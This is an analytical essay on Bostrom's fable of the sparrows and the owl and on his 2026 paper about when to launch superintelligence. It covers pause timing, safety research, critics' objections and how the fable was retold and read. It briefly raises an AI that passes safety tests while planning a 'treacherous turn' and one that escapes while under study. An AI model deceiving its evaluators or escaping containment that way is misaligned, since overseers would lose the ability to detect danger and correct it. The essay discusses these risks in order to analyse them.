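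The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. He rejects the view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, which would favor the young and a later date. He argues that people dislike great age mostly because of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

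### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, all years of safety research are equally productive. Bostrom doubts this, for much the same reason that the leading AI companies give for needing capable models to study. Before AGI exists, researchers can work only on theory and on weaker systems. Once they have it, they can run it in a confined setting, look for failures as they slowly raise its capabilities, and use it to help with the research. He expects this to bring a "safety windfall," followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out.

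One of his eight scenarios puts these numbers on it:

| Period | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 5% |
| First months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% |
| After that | 5 years | 5% |
| Later still | no limit | 2% |

The "slow to berth" half of the slogan refers to pausing after AGI arrives. The best pause is 9.4 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%.

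Bostrom reaches the "swift to harbor" half when he also lets the decision-maker shorten the first period. With a risk of 50%, the best plan is to skip all five years before AGI, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, because the risk falls little during those early years and people die in the meantime.

On Bostrom's figures, a 50% risk of extinction falls to about 39% by the time AGI arrives on the ordinary schedule, and to about 20% by the end of the pause. If developers skip the first five years, the risk at launch is about 26%. The faster plan adds about six percentage points to the chance of extinction, but it reaches launch before another 12% or so of today's population has died. Even with the pause, the chance of extinction in this example is at least one in five, which a reader who hears only the slogan may not realize.

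The short pause also follows directly from Bostrom's assumptions. Waits of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout his results, and each marks the end of one of his periods, when progress slows. Experiments on present models support the idea that having a real system helps, but nobody has measured a rate near 70% a year. If the productive period lasted ten years instead of one, the best pause would probably be much longer.

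A more serious difficulty is that in the model, AGI does no harm until somebody decides to launch it. The pause works only if the grace period, the time during which people can hold the system safely, lasts at least as long as the pause. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous once near-AGI systems exist, for example through new bioweapons or a war over the technology, and he treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. But his model has no term for the risk that the system escapes while people are still studying it.

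His treatment of testing has a similar gap. In one version of the model, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly as they make it safer. A system with a 95% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 95% of the time, and one with a 5% chance fails 5% of the time. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Bostrom is right that the date should depend on the test results, but a system capable of the "treacherous turn" he described would pass the tests.

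Progress in ordinary medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, even without AGI, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, since most people alive now could expect to live to see it. By his reasoning, research on aging is one of the best ways to give the remaining sparrows more time.

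### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody can just choose the date. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where outsiders see less of it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Enforcing a strict ban might require a system of control that stays in place after it is no longer needed.

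He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding "not today." Each generation of healthy, middle-aged leaders might have its own good reasons to wait a little longer.

Of the kinds of pause he considers, Bostrom is most comfortable with one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay later that year was a small step of this sort. But Bostrom estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead, which is less than most of the pauses he calculates for high initial risks. A longer pause would need governments, and so would bring in many of the dangers on his list. He does see room for a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs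 for a fixed time and let inspectors verify that they have.

The list is lopsided. Bostrom briefly mentions that campaigns for a pause might bring more money for safety work, but he gives no matching list of the ways hurrying toward AGI could go wrong. Developers who race to AGI may get there with worse security and with rivals close behind, and then find it very hard to stop.

### The patient has not signed

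Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, an odd omission for a philosopher who did so much to make people care about them. He also objects that it measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He thinks most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would find the question absurd and refuse to name a percentage.

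He also points out that for some settings the best date is now, even at a 95% risk. This is correct, but it happens only if safety research makes no progress. With progress of just 0.1% a year, the same model gives a wait of 16.9 years.

Häggström's best objection concerns consent. A surgeon doesn't operate on a patient who refuses, and building superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom never discusses this in the paper. When LessWrong readers raised a similar point, he answered that one can study what would be good for the patient without settling who should decide, and that the real decision will probably come out of a process that is far from ideal. That fairly describes what his paper does, but he chose the comparison with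 surgery, where the patient's consent matters as much as the odds.

Other LessWrong readers complained that ordinary people want things the calculation omits, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he does discuss family, and that he expects concern for children, which favors a later date, to roughly cancel out concern for parents, which favors an earlier one. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in the analysis he had put off. This concedes a good deal, because that wish is common.

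Even a modest concern for the future makes the best launch date later. One commenter modified Bostrom's model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the earlier example, where a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch moves from 9.4 years to about 19.6, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%.

The angriest exchange was about the stance itself. One reader compared it to the outlook of a sociopath who will kill anyone to stay alive. The comparison is unfair, because the stance gives equal weight to everyone now living. Another commenter welcomed the paper for taking the deaths of living people seriously. The first critic made a better argument that any earlier generation could have used this reasoning to risk everything on a slim hope of immortality, and people today would probably not be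 here. Bostrom answered that he had written other papers from the impersonal stance, that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people, and that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view they don't fully share.

His critics also thought he had stated conditional results as plain facts, and there is some evidence for this in the wording. In the version on Bostrom's website, it becomes "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the LessWrong copy has "plausible," which is the right word. A reader predicted that people would quote the slogan and forget the conditions. Bostrom agreed that this was likely and added that he had never been good at staying on message.

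### What he said before

The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (February 2026). Its readers may have been less surprised than Häggström, because Tyler Cowen, one of the blog's two authors, had linked to an earlier Bostrom interview with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist." *Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes that interview, with the British site UnHerd, in which Bostrom spent most of the time on existential risk and then said that people might overreact and never build AGI, which would be a tragedy.

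Bostrom had never been against superintelligence. At the Royal Society in 2015, a year after *Superintelligence* was published, he said that it would be tragic if people never developed machine intelligence. Chapter 14 of the book has a short section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed." The last chapter makes reducing existential risk the main moral priority, but "from an impersonal and secular perspective." In a 2003 paper, he had argued that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Both perspectives were part of his position from the start, but for two decades he wrote mostly about the impersonal one.

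He also told LessWrong readers that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some seats in a "moral parliament," his metaphor for a mind that gives several ethical theories a share of the vote. The paper is therefore weak evidence that he now favors hurrying overall.

Bostrom's emphasis has still changed. Around the time of the book he favored waiting until people could build superintelligence safely, and according to The New Yorker's 2015 profile he worried that the control problem would take longer to solve than AI itself. That worry is a reason to want as much time as possible before the egg arrives. In 2026 he expects the most valuable work to come just after it arrives, and he spends several pages on the dangers of stopping and very few on the dangers of haste. Häggström thinks Bostrom should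 answer for choosing to publish this part first, and he has a point, since developers who find the conclusion convenient will act on it before any sequel appears.

This plan still differs from Pastus's, because Bostrom assumes that some birds are working on taming throughout, and he wants the whole flock to stop and help them before the owl leaves its cage. He and Scronkfinkle now disagree mainly about how much those birds can achieve before the flock has an egg.

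In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, Steven Levy summarized the paper's argument as the claim that a small chance of annihilation might be worth the risk, which is much milder than a limit of 97%. When Levy asked Bostrom why his recent writing was more optimistic than his 2014 book, Bostrom called himself a "fretful optimist."

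## Why does the story have no ending?

In the fable's last sentence, Bostrom writes that it "is not known how the story ends," but he makes his admiration for Scronkfinkle "and his followers" clear by dedicating the book to them.

Bostrom chose to leave the fate of his invented sparrows unknown, as if he were a chronicler whose records had run out. This suits the fable's mock-antique voice. He dedicates the book to "Scronkfinkle and his followers", a grand word for the one or two birds who stay behind with Scronkfinkle, and one that lets readers count themselves as followers too.

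The extract from Bostrom's book on the Oxford University Press blog omits the last sentence, which contains the dedication. Readers could still tell from the title that the fable was unfinished. The publisher may have dropped the sentence because "this book" would make no sense in a blog post. At least one later work lists the blog version in its bibliography, and anyone who follows that reference will miss the dedication too.

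In his New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian quotes only the first half of the sentence and leaves out the dedication. This makes Bostrom sound as if he had no preference between the two groups of sparrows.

### What an ending would change

If the owl ate the sparrows, the fable would be a prediction that superintelligence will destroy humanity, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know that. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, he wrote that he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster of any kind below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. Even a risk that high leaves some chance that humanity survives.

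If the sparrows tamed the owl in time, the fable could reassure readers that a few clever birds will always find the answer before it is too late, and that the others can keep searching for eggs.

Any ending would also tempt readers to judge Pastus by what happened instead of by what he knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In a 1988 study, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told students about a doctor who went ahead with a risky heart operation. The students rated the decision more highly if the patient in their version survived, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

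Bostrom can side with Scronkfinkle without knowing how things turned out, because Scronkfinkle objects to the plan itself, before anyone has found an egg. If the owl happened to grow up gentle, Pastus would look wise, but he would still have taken a reckless gamble, just as a man who drives home drunk is reckless even if he hits nobody. Scronkfinkle would have been right to worry even if the flock never found an egg and he looked like a worrier who had wasted his friends' time.

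The best-known story without an ending is probably Frank Stockton's "The Lady, or the Tiger?" (1882). A man has to open one of two doors, with a bride behind one and a tiger behind the other, and a princess who loves him signals which to choose. She has already decided whether to save him for another woman or let him die, and the reader has to guess which. In Bostrom's fable, the sparrows' fate is still undecided, because the birds at home may or may not work out how to tame an owl before the scouts return.

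Bostrom had finished a fable before. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), which he first wrote in 2001, people eventually build a missile and kill the dragon, and the king regrets that they started so late. Bostrom then explains the moral. He could end that story because he had no doubt that people should try to defeat aging. The sparrows face a problem that he didn't know how to solve. They would also have reason to regret starting late if the flock came home with an egg before they had learned to tame an owl.

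### What Bostrom has said about his fables

In the interview with Fitch, published by the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Bostrom talked about how he writes fables but gave no reason for leaving this one unfinished. Fitch had asked about his use of literary forms in general and mentioned the sparrows as one of several examples. Bostrom said that his fables "arrive intuitively" and reflect his "world model." He contrasted himself with writers who draw on life experience and might write about sunsets or flowers, saying that he lives in a "little atlas of theoretical conceptions."

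He added that this kind of self-expression rests on "a strategic assessment of what is needed." That makes it harder to guess why the fable is unfinished. It may have simply come to him without an ending, or he may have been thinking about what was needed and left the ending off for its effect on readers. Both could be true, since writers often keep something unplanned because it works.

Years later, Bostrom compared writing *Deep Utopia* to jumping on a wild beast as it runs away, with "no precise control over where it's going," according to Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*. That 2024 book is about what people would do with their lives if technology had solved their practical problems. The comparison fits the first explanation a little better, but it concerns a different book.

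One of his pictures may be a better clue. Bostrom showed Khatchadourian a collage called "At Sea," in which a pale man clings to a barrel in a black ocean. Bostrom said that when the man gets tired he will sink and become fish food, or maybe a current will take him to land. "We don't know," he said. The remaining sparrows are in much the same situation, since they can only keep going and hope they have enough time. Bostrom seems to like ending a scene while the outcome is still unknown.

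Bostrom's "world model" narrows down the possible endings. He told Khatchadourian that he favors the extremes, in which humanity either becomes something far greater than it is now or perishes. He has also argued that the distant future may be easier to predict than the near one, just as we may not know where a traveler will be in an hour but can be sure she will have arrived in five. If the fable reflects this view, the flock's story probably ends very well or very badly, and the least likely ending is one in which the owl helps a little with the nests and changes nothing else.

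### Futures that make good stories

Bostrom has a general reason to distrust endings, which he calls good-story bias. In *Existential Risks*, he supposed that people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films, television and novels. They would then overestimate the chance of any future that makes a good story, because it feels familiar. He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilization to take its place. Such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, but that outcome may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots.

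He recommended correcting for this by giving dull possibilities more credence and exciting ones less. Doing so would shift probability toward the risks that are hardest to turn into a story, and might also raise the estimate of total risk.

The bias is toward interesting outcomes, which need not be happy. Bostrom told Fitch that a good story usually has humanlike characters who face growing difficulties and solve them, though not too quickly. Fitch thought the bleakest scenarios in *Superintelligence* were hard to imagine. Bostrom disagreed and said it is easy to imagine the world suddenly blowing up but hard to make a plot out of it.

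This would be a good reason to leave the fable unfinished, since a battle with the owl or a last-minute discovery by Scronkfinkle is the sort of scene that people overrate. But Bostrom doesn't connect the two subjects in the interview, so the link is only an inference. The part he did write is also a good story already. Nobody listens to its one-eyed outsider, and anyone who has read a few such stories expects the outsider to be proved right.

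It is less convincing to infer from Bostrom's remark to Fitch that "panic is not what we need" that he spared the sparrows to keep his readers calm. He was talking about the whole book, which discusses human extinction at length, so killing the sparrows on the first page would hardly have made it more alarming. He also told Fitch that he hadn't really had a target audience in mind, and had tried to write what an earlier version of himself would have found useful.

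Bostrom's dislike of science fiction may be more relevant. He told Khatchadourian that anyone can think of something extreme, and that what matters is finding "sufficient reason for updating our credence function," or a reason to change how strongly we believe things. No ending he invented for the owl would give readers such a reason. The fable can illustrate why the order of the work matters, and it has done so once the flock has flown off.

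### Two explanations from other people

The most definite explanation comes from The Independent's 2023 article *What is superintelligence?*, which says Bostrom deliberately left the story open because he believes humanity is still hunting for the egg. The article doesn't quote him or cite an interview for this, so it may be the journalist's own interpretation.

The fable may have no ending because Bostrom believed the search was still going on when he wrote it. This explanation is reasonable, since the story stops about where AI research stood in 2014, and it suits a narrator who pretends to be reporting events. But Bostrom's belief doesn't show that this was his reason for stopping there. Writers of fables regularly describe things that haven't happened, and he could have done the same.

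Marcelo Gleiser interpreted the missing ending without claiming to know Bostrom's intentions. He wrote that the fable has "no real ending" and that our own story with intelligent machines doesn't have one either. For him, the crucial question is "how we will decide to end it."

Gleiser's view is more hopeful than the fable because it assumes that people will be able to choose the ending. The sparrows make their decision at the start, in a burst of excitement, and Scronkfinkle can't get them to reconsider. Once an untamed owl is too strong to correct, the flock can no longer decide what happens. Gleiser's "we" also has to include competing companies and governments, none of which can choose the ending alone. He is right about the period before AI becomes too strong to correct, when people can still change the order of the work.

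Gleiser also misremembers the last scene. In his summary, the fable ends with sparrows going out to look for an egg. Bostrom follows the search party only until it takes off, then returns to the sparrows who stayed home, so the reader wonders more about whether they will be ready than about what the search party will find.

### Endings that readers supply

Some readers read the fable as a tragedy, even though Bostrom didn't write one. Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, thinks the fable should settle the discussion and asks, "Oh Scronkfinkle, why didn't they listen to you?" The question is fair, since the flock does ignore Scronkfinkle, but it is the kind people ask after a disaster. Eden also says he would use a time machine to give everyone a copy of the book. Yet he doesn't count today's language models as true AI, so by his own account the owl egg has not been found yet.

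The Independent's article contains two other possible endings, though it presents neither as a continuation of the fable. In one, the owl tames the sparrows. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson suggested in a 2015 conversation with Elon Musk that AI would treat people like pet Labradors, keeping the docile ones and getting rid of the violent ones. This assumes that a superintelligence would have some use for people, or at least enjoy their company, but one whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to keep them as pets.

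In the other ending, a sparrow prepares a shelter for itself. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had stored guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and other supplies for an emergency. The Independent takes this as a sign that he had heeded Bostrom's fable. Storing supplies is an odd way to heed it, because Scronkfinkle wants the flock to learn to tame an owl, and a private store would be useful only if nobody had learned and the disaster were mild enough to hide from.

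In *SentioIntelligence*, a student named Luis Correa tells his own story about a robot called Luca, set in a future United States where the rich talk about space and the poor can only look up at the sky. People there retell an old tale about sparrows who wanted an owl to take care of them and never considered that it might want something else. Luca doesn't want to be that owl and leaves to explore the stars. The people left behind realize that smarter robots weren't all that mattered and agree to share what they have.

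Correa describes the story as inspired by Bostrom's fable, but it is more a reply than a continuation. It depends on Luca being kind from the start. Correa writes that people made Luca to think, feel and understand, and the robot's concern about inequality seems to follow from that. Bostrom would object that understanding doesn't guarantee concern, and that a machine could leave for the stars and take the Earth's materials with it. The departure itself is closer to his thinking than it looks. In their interview, Fitch raised a possibility from Bostrom's book, that a machine told to work out what people really want might find that they would rather be independent, and shut itself down.

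The happiest ending, with a tame owl and an easy life for the flock, may be the hardest to write. Bostrom told Fitch that literature has many convincing dystopias but few utopias where anyone would want to spend the rest of time. He said that trying to explain how good the future could be feels like being in a room with a low ceiling. Fitch wondered what purpose people would have left if machines did everything for them. Bostrom compared people in that position to a child, who doesn't have to earn a living and does things because they are enjoyable or worth doing in themselves. The sparrows wanted an owl because they were tired of building nests, and they would have to find out whether they could be content living that way.

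## How widely has the fable been read, and do readers take its meaning?

More than 20,000 people have rated *Superintelligence* on the book site Goodreads, and others who haven't read the book have come across the fable in newspapers, blogs or readers' reviews. Press retellings usually include the flock's mistake but leave out the birds who stay behind to work on taming. Without an explanation, many readers may not realize that the story is about machines.

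### How many readers?

The New York Times ranked the book seventeenth on its list of best-selling science books for August 2014. The American publication date was September 1, so these buyers presumably got early copies or e-books. Khatchadourian called it "a Times best-seller" the following year. *Artificial intelligence* (Financial Times, 2016) described it as surprising that such a book had made the New York Times bestseller list, and Bostrom's website still calls it a New York Times bestseller. The description is fair for the science list, but many people will take it to mean the main nonfiction list, where competition is much stiffer.

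A rank also doesn't show how many copies a book sold, and Bostrom's website gives no sales figure. It mentions translations into more than 30 languages, but that number covers all his writings.

By August 2026, Bostrom's book had 21,628 ratings on Goodreads, averaging about 3.85 out of 5, and 2,052 reviews. It probably has far more readers than that, because most people who read a book never rate it there. In February 2026, the Goodreads page for the Russian edition listed 78,887 people who wanted to read the book and 8,111 who were reading it. Those totals almost certainly cover all editions, since Goodreads pools them.

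Eight thousand current readers on Goodreads is a lot for a book that old, though many of them have probably given up without updating their status. The Telegraph called it "a damn hard read," which Bostrom quotes among the praise on his website. One Goodreads reviewer abandoned it as too hypothetical. Another, the science writer Brian Clegg, recommended the first handful of chapters to everyone and the rest mainly to students of philosophy or AI. But the fable comes before the preface, so even people who gave up early have probably read it, and it must have more readers than any of the book's arguments.

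In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom and his institute, Ough (2025) partly credits the book's success to Bostrom's "knack for storytelling." This is plausible, but the effect of his storytelling is hard to separate from other causes. In August 2014, the month of the science list, Elon Musk told his Twitter followers that the book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended the book soon afterward. Either endorsement could have sold many copies to people who had never heard of the fable.

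### People who met only the fable

Anyone could read the fable for free on Oxford University Press's blog. The page doesn't show how many people visited, but the links under it show some of the places where the fable was later mentioned. A Spanish-language page listed it as an article by Bostrom. A later bibliography combined the book's title with the fable's, as "Superintelligence: The unfinished fable of the sparrows."

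The publisher helped these readers by opening Bostrom's extract with a short introduction about owls, robots and what would happen if people built machines that surpassed their own general intelligence. Anyone who starts there knows the subject before the fable begins. In the book, the explanation comes after the fable.

On Goodreads, Riku Sayuj reprinted nearly the whole fable for "future readers" because he thought it expressed the book's one central idea. Otherwise, he thought the book had too many ideas and developed too few of them, and he gave it three stars. People who read only his review learn the story and its subject, but not its dedication to Scronkfinkle.

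Other prominent reviewers on the site explained the danger with different animals. Manny asked how a mouse could keep a human being under control. Clif Hostetler compared people to a beetle crawling on the floor, and Bradley imagined being an ant that meets a child with a magnifying glass. All three convey the gap in intelligence much better than an owl and a sparrow do. But they leave out what the two sparrows argue about, which is whether to learn how to tame an owl before finding an egg. A mouse gains nothing by starting early on how to control people. So Hostetler concluded that "our goose is cooked," whereas Scronkfinkle thought it worth studying how to tame an owl.

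### What the retellings changed

Tom Chivers reviewed the book for the Telegraph on August 10, 2014, and found it difficult but rewarding. A widely read online summary of the fable calls the owl the sparrows' "servant," citing his review. Bostrom doesn't use that word in the fable, but it fairly describes what the flock wants.

Later retellings changed more. This table compares four of them with the original:

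| Version | Who objects | Why the flock puts off taming | Birds who stay to work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Scronkfinkle | Finding an egg is hard enough | Two or three |
| Gleiser, 2014 | A minority | No reason given | None |
| Khatchadourian, 2015 | Nobody | The search will be so difficult | None |
| The Independent, 2023 | Several birds | No reason given | None |
| Ough, 2025 | Scronkfinkle | No reason given | None |

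In his October 2014 retelling for NPR, Gleiser says the sparrows were tired of hunting for food as well as making nests. In the original, nobody complains about food, and the flock has the Pavilion of Unlimited Grain. The addition makes the sparrows more dependent on the owl but doesn't affect the fable's argument.

Gleiser's other change does affect the fable's meaning. In his version, the minority objects that nobody knows how to domesticate an owl, which raises the question of how the birds could learn without having one. Bostrom's remaining sparrows run into that difficulty only after they have started work. The difficulty is a poor objection to the plan, because if sparrows can learn only from a live owl, they have a reason to go and get one. Gleiser's dissenters also seem to oppose having an owl at all, while Bostrom's Scronkfinkle asks only that the sparrows think about taming first.

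In Khatchadourian's profile, the sparrows look for an egg "to steal." In Bostrom's fable, Pastus suggests finding an abandoned owlet, "or maybe an egg," and doesn't mention theft. The change doesn't affect the argument about timing, but a stolen egg has parents who might come after the thieves, and nothing in Bostrom's account of AI corresponds to them. Theft also makes the flock guilty of something worse than poor planning, so any disaster would look like a punishment. At least one blogger who learned of the fable from the profile repeated the theft detail that December.

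In other respects, Khatchadourian's version is the most faithful of the four to the fable's reasoning. It is the only one to include Pastus's argument that finding an owl egg will be so hard that taming the owl can wait. Khatchadourian keeps the story to a few lines by leaving out Scronkfinkle, so nobody in his flock notices the mistake.

The most damaging change is a line that Bostrom never wrote. The online summary that cites Chivers has the other sparrows ask, "Why not get the owl first and work out the fine details later?" This appears to be a paraphrase by Tim Adams, who retold the fable in the Observer in June 2016. Adams was making a joke of Pastus's reply, and a reader of his article would probably have understood that, but the summary puts the line in quotation marks as if the sparrows had said it.

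The invented line changes the flock's fault to foolishly thinking the problem is small. Pastus would hardly call taming a fine detail, because he says it is "exceedingly difficult." An AI developer who takes safety seriously could read the altered version and feel innocent. The real Pastus is much closer to such a developer, because he knows the work is hard and still goes for the egg first.

The same summary has the owl freeing the sparrows for "a life of leisure," another phrase that isn't in the fable. The phrase appeared again in The Independent in 2023, so some writers may have worked from earlier retellings instead of from Bostrom, which would help explain how changes build up. The Independent's article oddly says the sparrows plan to "capture" the egg, but it states the order correctly, with several birds warning that the flock should learn to tame an owl before raising one.

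In his April 2026 review, Terence Eden thinks the fable ought to settle the matter, but he doesn't paraphrase it. His page is the only one of these with a view count, about 1,161, which is tiny compared with a national newspaper's readership.

All four retellings in the table leave out the birds who stay behind, and The Independent even has the sparrows devote "all their efforts" to the egg. A journalist with only a paragraph for the fable is likely to cut the two or three birds who sit at home making slow progress. But those birds show what Bostrom wants people to do. Without them, the fable becomes a familiar story about an ignored warning, and readers who agree with the warning have no example to follow.

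### An informal test on acquaintances

gallabytes, the commenter who observed that an AI could be "born tamed," began with high hopes for the fable. In September 2014, in KatjaGrace's reading group, gallabytes called it a very clean introduction to the dangers of AI. Even people who had never read a word on the subject would see where the book was going, gallabytes thought, if they had the story and the book's title.

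gallabytes then tried this on "a bunch of acquaintances" and added the result to the same comment. Most of them came nowhere near the intended message, although they knew the title. They were much more likely to think the story was about the "futility of subjugating nature to humanity's whims." gallabytes found this worrying for anyone who hoped to make the case to the general public.

The result deserves some trust because it contradicted what gallabytes had just written, but the test was very rough. gallabytes didn't report how many people took part, what question they answered or who judged the answers. The readers were acquaintances, so they may have resembled one another in age, education and interests. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the fable did worse than a plain paragraph about AI would have.

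The missing number matters. If eight out of ten acquaintances had missed the point, the 95% margin of error would put the share of the public who would miss it anywhere from about 44% to 97%, even if gallabytes had chosen the ten at random. The uncertainty is larger because they were acquaintances.

The date also matters because in 2014 the word "superintelligence" could easily have suggested a brilliant person or a spy agency, and the book's subtitle doesn't mention machines. Few people had talked to a capable chatbot then. A reader seeing the same title today would probably think of AI much sooner, so readers might do better on a repeat of the test even with the same story.

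The commenters who replied to gallabytes had no such trouble understanding the fable. They went straight to asking how to control owls and how far the comparison with AI holds. But they had all come to discuss a book about AI, so they already knew the owl stood for AI.

### Why the story looks like one about nature

gallabytes's acquaintances were not being obtuse. All the characters are animals, the season is nest-building season, and the plan is to raise a wild creature and put it to work. Scronkfinkle talks about domestication and taming, words that people normally use for horses and dogs. The phrase "the control problem" comes at the very end and means little to somebody who hasn't read the preface. Even the cover would have pointed the wrong way, because it shows an owl.

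The text also gives some support to the reading that the task is futile. Someone who remembers Scronkfinkle's warning of ruin, but forgets that he only asked the sparrows to think about taming owls first, will conclude that sparrows should leave owls alone. Bostrom never shows the remaining sparrows succeeding.

The acquaintances took the owl for nature instead of a machine, which a single sentence can correct, as the publisher's introduction does. Their other mistake, which is much harder to correct, was to take the lesson to be that the whole attempt is hopeless, when Bostrom's point is about what to do first.

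A reader can know that the owl is an AI and still make the second mistake, which is to think that Bostrom wants nobody to build superintelligence. He has never argued that. On his website, Bostrom complains of misconceptions among people who have read only portions of his work, such as the belief that he is "anti-AI." He doesn't mention the fable there, but more people have read it than any other portion of his work.

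### Experiments on analogies

Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people often fail to apply a story to a problem in another field. In papers published in 1980 and 1983, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays when any ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Only about 10% of students found this solution without help.

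Other students first read about a general who could not send his whole army down one road to a fortress, so he divided it and sent small groups along many roads at once. About 30% of these students solved the medical problem. When the researchers told students that the story might help, about 75% solved it. So most students could use the comparison, but fewer than half of those noticed it on their own.

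The acquaintances had a harder task than these students. The students were given the tumor problem, while gallabytes's readers had to guess what problem the story was about, with only a one-word title as a hint. Aesop's editors usually printed a moral, and we should expect readers to fail in this way with almost any fable that lacks one.

In the 1983 paper, Gick and Holyoak also found that students did better without a hint if they had read two similar stories and described what the stories had in common. This suggests teaching the fable alongside a second story and asking students what the two share. The second story might be Szilard and the chain reaction, or any case in which people built something dangerous before they had a way to control it. The gorillas in Bostrom's preface are not a good choice because they never had a decision to make.

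It is less clear that an animal comparison changes what people want done. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an invented city. Those who read that crime was a beast preying on the city were more inclined to suggest policing and prisons, while those who read that it was a virus infecting the city were more inclined to suggest social reform. By analogy, people might want to cage an AI if it is compared to an owl, but give it a good upbringing if it is compared to a child. But Gerard Steen and colleagues didn't find the effect in follow-up experiments in 2014, so a single image can't be counted on to change opinion on policy.

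Research on metaphors for AI has mostly concerned products. In a 2020 experiment by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues, people planned a trip with a chatbot after reading a comparison that made it sound more or less competent, such as a trained professional or a toddler. Those led to expect less competence rated the chatbot better afterward. The experiment measured satisfaction with a present-day tool, so it offers little evidence about how people judge the danger of a future one.

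### What a proper test would measure

A better version of gallabytes's test would be cheap. Researchers could recruit several hundred adults who had never heard of the fable and give each of them, at random, one of these texts:

- the fable with the book's title;
- the fable with the publisher's introduction;
- a press retelling without the birds who stay behind;
- a plain paragraph of the same length that makes the argument about AI directly.

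Each reader would then explain in their own words what the text was about and what the sparrows, or the people, should have done. Graders who didn't know which version a reader had seen would score the two answers separately. An answer such as "machines, and they should never build them" would count as right about the subject but wrong about the lesson.

The researchers could also ask about a new case, such as a company that expects to have a powerful system in five years and wants to know when to start on safety. A reader who has understood the fable should say to start now. The main reason to write a fable is that people may remember a story better than a plain argument, and asking again a month later would show whether they do.

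The researchers would need about 160 readers for each text to detect a difference between, say, 30% and 45% getting the lesson right. If the plain paragraph did as well as the fable on every measure, including the later one, the story would add little to the lesson. I would guess the fable does worse at first and better after a month, but we can't tell from gallabytes's acquaintances.

### Readers who understood and went looking for the egg

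Some of the book's best-known readers understood it. Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. The Independent reports that about a year after reading it, he co-founded OpenAI with Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others who shared his worries, to understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI. The newspaper also describes OpenAI as leading the hunt for the owl's egg.

Altman might answer that he is trying to find the egg and learn to tame the owl at the same time. In 2023 he wrote that trying to stop superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky" and would need something like a global surveillance regime. This is close to the argument about rival flocks. Whether or not it is right, it shows that a person can understand the fable completely and still help build superintelligence.

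The number of readers who understand the fable's point is a poor guide to its effect. A few hundred people decide how fast the leading companies build AI and how much they spend on safety, and most of them have probably heard the argument many times. Bostrom seems disappointed with the result. Next to *Superintelligence* on his website, he writes that people could have used the years since to prepare, but "mostly spent the time on the couch munching potato chips." He now sees some alarm but isn't sure people can prepare in time.
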